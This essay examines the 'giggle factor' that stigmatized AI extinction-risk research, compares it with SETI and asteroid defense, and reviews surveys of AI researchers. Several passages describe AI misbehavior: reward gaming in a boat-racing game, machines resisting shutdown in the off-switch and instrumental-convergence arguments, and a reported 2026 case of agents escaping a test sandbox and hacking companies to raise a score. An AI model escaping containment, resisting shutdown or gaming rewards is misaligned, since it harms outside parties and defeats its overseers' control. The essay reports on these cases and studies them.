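SETI researchers probably meet with more amusement, and less anger, than these psychologists feared. Even so, a subject can lose funding just because reviewers do not take it seriously. AI risk may fall in between, since some critics consider its claims harmful as well as silly. Tolerance may vary by subject, since 28 percent of the professors in the UFO survey said they might vote against a colleague's tenure.

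### How asteroid impacts became a government task

Wright and Oman-Reagan list protection against asteroid impacts among the subjects with a giggle factor, yet the US government now pays for it. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometers wide had caused the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. They had found unusual amounts of iridium, a metal rare in Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, in a thin layer of clay from that time. In 1991 other scientists identified a buried crater in Mexico, about 180 kilometers across, as the probable impact site.

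Congress asked NASA to study the danger of asteroid impacts in 1990, a year after an asteroid several hundred meters wide had passed within twice the Moon's distance. In 1992, NASA's advisers proposed a network of six telescopes, which they called the Spaceguard Survey after a project in a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The government did not pay for the telescopes.

In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some about as large as Earth. That summer, less than a year after Congress canceled SETI, the House science committee asked NASA for a plan to find the larger comets and asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide within ten years. Congress extended the goal in 2005 to asteroids as small as 140 meters. In 2022 NASA deliberately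 crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

The evidence mattered, but it took 18 years to get from the dinosaur hypothesis to NASA's goal. The clay layer showed how much damage an impact could do, and the comet showed that large impacts still happen. Comets hit Jupiter far more often than Earth, so the collision was weak evidence about the danger here, and it probably impressed politicians more than it should have. Other events in 1998 may also have helped. A newly discovered asteroid briefly seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth in 2028, and Hollywood released two films about impacts.

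The work received funding while it was still being ridiculed. Wright and Oman-Reagan cite a *USA Today* article headlined "'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists", which appeared in March 2003, almost five years after NASA adopted its goal. The work also became official policy despite having a name from science fiction.

Asteroid researchers had advantages that SETI lacks. They could use craters and known asteroids to estimate the danger, and their surveys found new asteroids every year, so NASA could report progress even if none threatened Earth. A SETI search may find nothing for decades. AI risk researchers can point to the size of a possible disaster, as asteroid researchers did, but they have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is. They can test existing systems for dangerous behavior, though a skeptic can accept the results and still doubt that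 they apply to more powerful systems.

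## What researchers on AI risk report about science fiction and doomsday comparisons

SETI researchers worried about AI decades before anyone made a career of it. In 1965, the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky named the creation of "artificial intelligent beings" as a crisis that might destroy a civilization. In 1971, scientists at the first US-Soviet conference on SETI discussed how AI might revolutionize or destroy the world (Charbonneau 2024, *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*). The risk mattered to their search because the number of civilizations they could hope to detect depended on how long civilizations last (the L in Drake's equation). Machines that outlived their makers might still transmit, so dangerous AI would not necessarily make the search hopeless. Many SETI scientists now think AI is what they are most likely to find.

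### From a private institute to Oxford and Berkeley

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), the institute first hoped to build a safe and very powerful AI itself, and only later concentrated on the dangers. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which technology advances too fast for people to understand, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect Christ to take believers up to heaven.

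The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. Yudkowsky also wrote a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, which made the subject easy to associate with fiction. Many prominent researchers credit the work with helping to draw them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

In 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the subject an academic home. *The Misfit Prodigy* describes how Bostrom learned that a rich philanthropist named Martin planned to fund research on the future, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, though the details are hazy after two decades. Persuading one donor may have been easier than persuading a panel of reviewers who had never heard of the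 subject.

Bostrom's best-known example resembles the furniture factory that worried Huw Price. A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory, and it stops people from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. A more modest goal, such as making one million paperclips and then shutting down, might not help. The machine can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into equipment for recounting them. The example is funny, and people may remember the paperclips and forget the argument.

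Other researchers restated such worries as mathematical problems. In one, designers give a machine points for letting people press its off switch. If the reward is too small, the machine scores higher by resisting, and if it is too large, by making people press the switch. Burden explains that even a careful balance can fail, because the machine may take large risks and force a shutdown whenever one turns out badly. Readers can follow this reasoning without imagining a killer robot, though a skeptic can dispute whether real machines will pursue points in this way.

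Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied to it in an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom relied on surveys of AI researchers to judge when human-level AI might arrive, then cited a survey of his own. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* answered that the book was influential because of its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed. The dispute was mostly about evidence, although a headline about what experts think also signals to readers which side is respectable.

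Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was harder to dismiss as an outsider. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes him as trying to be an ambassador on the subject to other academics. Russell liked to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had declared atomic energy unfeasible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is a single case chosen in hindsight, and experts also dismiss many ideas that do fail. Russell founded a research center at Berkeley in 2016 and published a book on AI risk, *Human Compatible*, in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) warned that much of the book would be familiar to anyone who had been paying attention.

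### How colleagues regarded the subject

Huw Price, who helped plan the Cambridge center for the study of existential risk in 2012, recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) telling Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees, who had compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, agreed and said that was why the project mattered. They decided to use the reputations of Cambridge and their supporters to offset this. Rees's two positions are compatible, because a person can dismiss a predicted date for the singularity and still want someone to check whether AI is dangerous.

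Price describes a "reputation trap", in which a subject is so disreputable that anyone who approaches it with an open mind becomes disreputable too. Others avoid the subject, and colleagues ignore any evidence from the people who study it. This is close to Goffman's courtesy stigma, but Price adds that the trap keeps scientists from asking whether the subject deserves its reputation. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the Sun can happen at around room temperature. The example is risky because most physicists were skeptical after other laboratories could not reproduce the original results. In 2017 his center held a workshop for people who felt they had faced this problem in their own work, including a speaker on AI risk.

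David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote off research on AI risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Her comparison is partly about how advocates behave, and a chemist who kept pressing colleagues to join a cause might also make them suspicious.

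In 2022 two safety researchers wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" (making an AI's goals match human values) were "generally toxic words" in machine learning. They said people often derided discussions of superintelligence as "not serious" or "science fiction". When a reader objected that a survey of AI researchers had looked more sympathetic, one of the two replied that the remark rested mainly on the other's experience in the field. The same researcher added, fairly, that surveys do not always show how people feel about a research area.

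In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 magazine comment, Krueger wrote that he had once assumed AI researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he thought the main reasons were cultural and historical. By his account, several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

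In one of those arguments, Krueger imagines a system with a 99 percent chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1 percent chance of escaping and killing everyone. Many people might use it even if they knew the odds. If 100 people did, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63 percent. The numbers are invented, but the argument doesn't assume that the machine is evil, because the danger comes from people who weigh their own gains more heavily than everyone else's losses.

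In a January 2023 interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger said that machine learning researchers and people worried about extinction each failed to appreciate the other's perspective. He considered this a practical problem because he did not expect a purely technical solution to be safe enough. He thought people would at some point have to agree not to build or release certain systems, and that this would require the support of many academics.

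Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, gives a different account of why he ignored the risk for most of his career. In a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that human-level AI had seemed decades or centuries away and that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He had read Russell's book before it was published and understood the argument, but had gone on "looking the other way". He also thought it was painful for scientists to consider that their life's work might be destructive. He does not mention fear of ridicule among his reasons.

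### Is there documented harm to careers?

These accounts describe scorn, but none identifies a researcher who lost a job, a grant or a publication because colleagues found AI risk ridiculous. Krueger's career shows that an open advocate could succeed. He was an assistant professor at Cambridge, with seven doctoral students, when he gave the 2023 interview. Mila, a Montreal AI institute, now lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal with a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and describes his work as focused on reducing the risk of human extinction. His success shows only that the harm was not universal, because anyone whom the stigma kept out of a university would not have such a profile.

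The Oxford institute, which closed in April 2024 after 19 years, is the most visible loss. By its own account, the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds", which could mean anything from contempt for the subject to an ordinary administrative dispute.

Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in funding research on aligning AI with human values. As with SETI, this could reflect ridicule, doubt or other priorities, and telling them apart would require a record of rejected proposals. In an online discussion of academic careers, one researcher said people often claimed that one "cannot publish" on certain subjects, but that this was rarely true. In that researcher's experience, an unfamiliar idea took more work to explain and justify, and the extra work usually improved the paper.

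The most specific account of obstacles to publication comes from a former OpenAI employee, who asked Transformer for anonymity because he feared retaliation. He described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not the quality of the work. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect the company to let them publish. Kempner found the same kind of fear among scientists whose grants Congress had attacked, but the company's motive was different, because a company that worries about a paper's effect on customers and regulators is taking the paper seriously.

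### Recasting the work as reliability

The two researchers who complained of toxic words also noticed that "safety" was becoming more acceptable. People had begun to associate it with reliability and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it), which computer scientists already respected. The same experiment can often serve both reliability and AI risk research, since a method that makes a customer service program more truthful might also help reveal whether a much more capable system is lying. SETI researchers did something similar when they adopted the term "technosignatures".

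*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends going further and arguing for safety research without relying on extinction. Its author had felt "Pascal mugged" on first hearing the extinction argument. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if you care only about the size of the reward multiplied by its probability, the stranger can always name a reward large enough to get your money. People who hear a warning of extinction as this kind of trick may stop listening, even if the speaker thinks the probability is high. Stating a specific problem avoids that reaction. One commenter listed such problems, including "proxy gaming", in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to track.

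Other commenters thought the respectable version of this research might leave out the hardest part. Academics need publications, so they may choose problems they can study in today's systems and neglect those that would arise only in much more powerful ones. One commenter warned that oversimplifying the problem could mislead people into thinking it was easy. The post's author replied that people make breakthroughs when they understand a problem in detail, not when they "float around vague ideas". Each may be right about a different kind of research.

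Relabeling can also work the other way once a subject attracts money. A commenter predicted that if a donor paid for a professorship in AI safety, the university would use the money for work its professors would have done anyway and add the right words to its press releases. Counting papers that mention safety would then exaggerate the field's growth, while in earlier years it would have missed researchers who avoided the word. Kempner's survey showed how many sex researchers changed their wording or their projects, but neither the post nor the 2022 remark shows this for AI researchers.

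### Separate institutes, forums and funders

The other response was to work outside universities. According to *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the early community thought academia was not ready to create the new field, and the glamour of Silicon Valley startups may also have drawn people away from it. Researchers built nonprofit organizations, training programs and online forums, mainly LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum.

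AI risk researchers had far more money than SETI researchers. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with ties to effective altruism, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI over about two years starting in January 2024. That is over 40 times what Wright counted in federal grants for SETI searches from 1993 to 2019. With such donors, the field could train newcomers without waiting for government reviewers' approval, so it largely escaped the funding loop that Wright described. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the $205 million figure in an article criticizing the field's insularity.

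Scorn from academics was only one reason researchers stayed outside academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in any other field. That is a long wait for someone who expects human-level AI within two years. Krueger once listed the reasons he heard from researchers who did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues, and fear of ridicule was not among them. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

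The drawback was less scrutiny from people who did not already agree. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in the field is not enough. Many researchers in the San Francisco area share offices, friends, homes and funders. Transformer reports complaints from academic specialists in language technology that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what goes on inside an AI model) "reinvent" or "rediscover" published methods.

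Separation can also make the stigma worse. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that the forum had endorsed arguments that relied on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". He said machine learning researchers saw this and concluded that people there were on "mount stupid", meaning they knew little but were very confident. Those researchers had a reason for their low opinion, but they might never read the better work on the forum. A community that expects contempt from academics also has less reason to write for them.

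Outside review might not have helped as much as critics think. Overworked reviewers in machine learning now use ChatGPT to review so many papers that a leading conference has published a statement condemning the practice. A commenter on the forum post argued that most progress in mechanistic interpretability had come from company laboratories. The post's author replied that academics had developed two of the most important methods in interpretability more broadly. The best evidence that the field can do without universities therefore comes from companies, which have their own reasons to withhold unwelcome results.

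### The comparison with religious apocalypse

Some critics think the forecasts follow a religious pattern. In a 2010 book, the religion scholar Robert Geraci found this pattern in popular works by AI and robotics researchers. These researchers were dissatisfied with the present world, expected a sudden break in history, and looked forward to a new life in perfected bodies or in computers. In 2023 critics told the *Washington Post* that claims about extinction by AI sounded "closer to a religion than research", as Price notes.

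The doomsday comparison is more than mockery if it offers another explanation for why people believe the AI forecasts. Prophecies of the end of the world have attracted devoted followers for thousands of years, and none has come true. A similar story about AI would probably attract followers whether or not it was true, so their number and sincerity are weak evidence for it. Believers in the AI forecasts also live and work closely together, recruit the young, and can postpone the predicted date when it passes. Outsiders can reasonably ask for better evidence than the group's confidence.

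The usual reply is that a claim can resemble a prophecy and still be true. Warnings of nuclear war also describe a sudden end to civilization, and nuclear weapons exist. Bengio similarly notes that nuclear power and spaceflight were science fiction before anyone achieved them. Time machines are also science fiction, and nobody has built one, so his examples show only that calling an idea science fiction doesn't establish whether it could become real.

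AI risk research also differs from religious prophecy. Geraci's writers mostly promised a kind of salvation, while AI risk researchers are trying to prevent a disaster by ordinary means such as testing, engineering and law. Some of their forecasts can also be shown to be wrong. In 2023 Bengio said with 90 percent confidence that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast will clearly have failed if it has not arrived by 2043. Burden traces a shift in the field from speculation before 2000 to mathematical arguments, then to experiments on real systems. The religious comparison was therefore a better criticism of the field in 2003 than it is now, but it still has some force when a forecast depends mainly on insiders' judgment. Bengio thinks "expressing certainty of upcoming doom" is as closed-minded as ridiculing other people's views as science fiction.

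### Weak evidence and present harms

A more damaging criticism comes from a team of researchers who take the danger seriously. Quoted by Transformer, they compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI supposedly pursues hidden goals, to ape language research 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped that apes could talk read too much into the animals' behavior. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The team warned that worry may lead these researchers to see rogue behavior in ambiguous results.

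The older theoretical arguments also have gaps. Many assume that an advanced AI will choose whatever action gives it the highest expected score. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously behave that way, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligent machine would. If it wouldn't, the paperclip argument is weaker.

A 2026 incident partly addresses the complaint about evidence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that some of its agents had broken out of a closed test system, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies. The companies suffered real damage, so the incident can't be dismissed as a hopeful reading of an odd transcript. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, which fits the old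 argument that a machine may do great harm in pursuit of a trivial goal. But hacking two companies is far from taking over the world, and a skeptic can still doubt that one leads to the other.

Other critics object that talk of extinction draws attention from harms that AI already causes, such as when biased software unjustly denies people homes or jobs. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" made this argument. It also suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The objection is strongest as an argument about priorities, because time and money are limited and only the present victims are certain to exist.

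Price replied that governments can deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions made now may limit what anyone can do later. He agreed that resources are finite but thought this was a reason to study the two together. Regulators who can inspect an AI company's systems for bias are probably better placed to inspect them for other dangers. But a particular grant or hour of a legislator's time can go to only one kind of risk, and in those cases his reply is weaker.

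Price also gave an example of the harm that scorn for a warning can do. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and another asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Price admitted the comparison is imperfect, since those engineers had designed the rockets they were worried about, while AI risk researchers are warning about machines that nobody has built.

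Price then suggested that the acceptable risk from AI should be lower than the risk of a serious airline accident. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. They know this rate from millions of flights, but nobody can measure a one in 10 million chance of a disaster that has never happened. Even for the space shuttle, which had already flown, NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 before the *Challenger* accident, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

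### What changed from 2023 to 2026

Early in 2023 a reporter at the White House asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone, and the press secretary could not hold back her laughter. That May, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's highest prize for their work on AI, were the lead signatories of the statement on extinction risk. According to Obsolete, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of other leading companies signed next. In September the president of the European Commission raised the risk in her annual address to the European Parliament. *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs Are Playing Dice* reports that by the end of the year Bengio had a commission to lead an international scientific report on the dangers of advanced AI.

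It is hard to tell how much these scientists' reputations helped make the subject respectable, as Price had hoped Cambridge's would, because their endorsements and new AI systems arrived within months of each other. Bengio changed his mind only after using ChatGPT, which he had first tried to catch making mistakes, and seeing its successor do better. Others who used these systems had less need of a famous scientist to tell them that powerful AI was no longer just science fiction.

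Young researchers became more interested in AI safety. Applications to MATS, a program that matches newcomers to the field with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer found that it was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Saphra, who had compared the field's old reputation to religious recruitment, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

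In July 2026, AI company employees warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace such work. One version of the statement lists 1,171 signatures, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher total a day after publication. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

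The statement's signatories asked for the option to slow down rather than an immediate pause. They never mentioned extinction in the main text, though one OpenAI employee added a comment that humanity had to coordinate "to survive". They may have avoided the word because it still put people off, or because more of them could agree on a request for better tools. They also explained that no company would slow down alone because each fears its rivals would pull ahead.

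The company heads went further on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and warning that AI agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. By then, three years after the White House press secretary had laughed at a similar warning, members of Congress were begging the speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI.

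Their support did not end the argument, but critics changed their accusation. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would favor the companies. He and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, and Amodei accepted that this limited how much democracies could slow down. Neither argument depends on finding the danger funny. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public because it had too much safety work to do. That looks like a real sacrifice, although the company may have had other reasons for the delay.

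The change is easier to see among companies, politicians and students than among professors. A company can quickly declare AI dangerous, but a university department that hires someone to study the danger may be committing itself for 30 years. Counting the tenured professors who work mainly on extinction risk, and the job candidates in the subject whom departments turned down, would show its academic standing better than a thousand signatures from people who already have jobs in AI.

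## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

People who study AI risk say that colleagues used to dismiss the subject as fringe. An early questionnaire went to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people at the time expected advanced AI to bring serious danger within decades, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

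Later surveys reached thousands of researchers. In one of the largest, the typical researcher gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In another, only about 3 percent of researchers named this danger when asked what worried them most. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think such a disaster is possible and still worry more about something else.

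### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run its survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 people (15 percent) took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that each person received one of three questions at random.

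| What respondents estimated the chance of | Number who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 1,321 | 5 percent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10 percent |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent |

Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. The median estimate was higher for a disaster caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI in any way, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

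Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and her coauthors cite an experiment in which college graduates read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating the risk from AI. Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. The researchers who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates than the rest. Still, the 5 percent figure is evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it is not a reliable measurement of the danger.

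The figure also covers more than extinction. A respondent who expected people to survive but permanently lose control of their future could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

Selection bias probably explains little of the result, although worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. The invitation offered payment and described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning danger. About 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The median answer was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

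A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used nearly the same wording with people who came to an event at Harvard. Before the event began, their average estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. (The researchers' average is higher than their median because a minority gave very high estimates.)

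### Asking what worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam (2025), in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted the answers by hand into about 50 topics. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and job losses (7.1 percent). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 percent, so the widely reported figure of 3 percent is accurate.

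However, the figure depends on how the team divided the topics. A further 4.0 percent of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0 percent the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0 percent people's loss of agency or meaning. If no answer fell under two of these headings, about 10 percent of researchers named some danger from advanced AI, about as many as named malicious use. But the percentages for all topics add up to about 137, so many answers must have been counted more than once. If these headings overlapped completely, the share was only 4 percent. Karanam combined the kinds of misuse into a single figure of nearly 25 percent, but gave no combined figure for the dangers of advanced AI.

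The UCL survey also had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey, 4 percent compared with 15 percent. AI Impacts made this comparison, and it is not a neutral judge of a rival survey. Neither team was neutral about the subject, either. Karanam traced the language of existential risk to "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology", and AI Impacts received money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of research on AI risk.

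Researchers name many more worries when they can choose from a list. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77 percent of the researchers in the UCL survey gave misinformation and fake news as a top concern when asked about particular risks. Fewer than 9 percent had mentioned it in answer to the open question. A low figure in the open question therefore does not show that researchers dismiss a risk.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much concern each of 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. Misinformation again came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly set goals ranked seventh, but more than 30 percent said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys therefore agree more than the headlines about them suggest. In both, researchers were more concerned about misinformation than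 about extinction, and in the AI Impacts survey they also thought the danger of extinction was real.

### How one person can give both answers

Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, probably not before 2070. She is also 95 percent sure that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. When AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction, she answers 5 percent. When UCL asks what worries her most, she writes "fake videos". Both answers are truthful, since people tend to worry about what is close and likely.

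If she instead ranked dangers by deaths multiplied by probability, extinction would easily come first, because a 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people would count as 400 million deaths. But few people worry in proportion to such calculations. She might also think nothing useful can be done about extinction yet, whereas she knows how to build a detector for fake videos.

AI Impacts found the same pattern when it asked about a problem raised by Stuart Russell, that a very capable machine may deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

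Embarrassment could also keep people who privately feared extinction from writing it in answer to an open question, because it sounds like a film. The UCL survey cannot rule this out, but the preference for nearer and more likely problems is enough to explain the result. A few respondents mentioned films themselves. One said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence "in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario" but about how people use much less intelligent systems.

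### Opening with extinction

Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, spoke to between 100 and 200 academics about AI safety as a student in Germany. Most were doctoral students, and the conversations ranged from chats beside a poster to talks and long discussions. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), he writes that people were less likely to take him seriously if he began with extinction. They tended to think he wanted attention or was trying a version of Pascal's mugging. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to tell what is happening inside an AI model.

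Listeners may have had good reasons for this reaction. Hobbhahn says he is skeptical when people claim that nuclear power plants or the overuse of fertilizer will end civilization, because he cannot think of a detailed way for it to happen. Someone who has never heard how AI could cause extinction is in the same position, so their reaction may be doubt that a better explanation might remove, rather than ridicule.

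Hobbhahn also found that academics saw AI safety as a risk to their careers. They knew that others often considered the field "not serious" or "too abstract", and they feared being unable to publish. Often they most wanted a way to combine the work with an academic career. Even those who agreed that the problem was very serious rarely changed their research, and some preferred to describe their existing work as safety. He does not report that any of them had been punished. A doctoral student who needs publications has reason to avoid any small new field, even one that nobody ridicules.

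These are one advocate's impressions, as Hobbhahn did not ask everyone the same questions or count the answers. He thought the conversations had become much easier over about three years, but he had also become more senior and had improved his pitch. A commenter who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members reported similar experiences, but added that the best way to start the conversation depended on the listener's politics. The commenter said that academics on the left responded more to concerns about bias and unemployment, while conservatives were often quite receptive to arguments about extinction.

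Hobbhahn found that professors and postdocs were the quickest to dismiss the subject, though he had met only a few professors. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was. Professors may be blunter with a student than in an anonymous survey, or the few Hobbhahn met may have been unusual.

### Gates's interviews

Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 86 researchers who had papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences. Most of those interviewed were senior graduate students. The invitation did not mention the risks of advanced AI, and each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when machines might become capable enough to do the job of a chief executive, then asked for reactions to two arguments:

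- Highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous.
- Highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and this is dangerous.

Many researchers accepted the argument about designers' intentions, partly because existing systems already depart from those intentions. In one boat racing game, an AI meant to win the race earned more points by circling in a corner to collect bonuses. The argument about shutdown met more resistance. Some said that people could physically stop a machine, or that designers would choose its goals differently. Others thought that people misusing AI was a bigger problem, or that nobody could plan for the failures of machines that might be centuries away.

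Nearly all the objections Gates describes concern the merits of the arguments. Once researchers had heard the arguments explained, they could usually say what they thought was wrong with them. They did complain about *Terminator*, but mostly out of frustration with how the public saw their field. This is modest evidence against the idea that AI researchers reject the risk merely because it sounds like science fiction. But people who agree to an hour's interview are unlikely to laugh at the interviewer, and may be more scornful among friends. Gates also argued back, which could have changed some of the answers.

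About 76 percent of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment. The majority who did not know the term "AI alignment" could not have been avoiding alignment research because of its reputation.

### Do skeptics know the arguments?

The argument about shutdown is an example of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things as means to those goals. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and so does one whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money and computing power would also help with almost any goal.

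In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people how well they knew this and other terms. Most respondents were academics, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship that Field also attended. All respondents had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in it for at least a year. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent responded.

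In Field's detailed results, 21 percent of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Most of them therefore did not know one of the central arguments for AI risk. Field's summary mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the term. The correct figure is at least 37 percent, and probably higher, since the 63 percent includes anyone who had heard only the name.

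People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The safety researchers probably strengthened it, since they both knew the terms and worried about the risk. Skepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, because people seldom read much about a subject they have already dismissed. The survey cannot distinguish people who were put off reading by ridicule from those who were merely busy.

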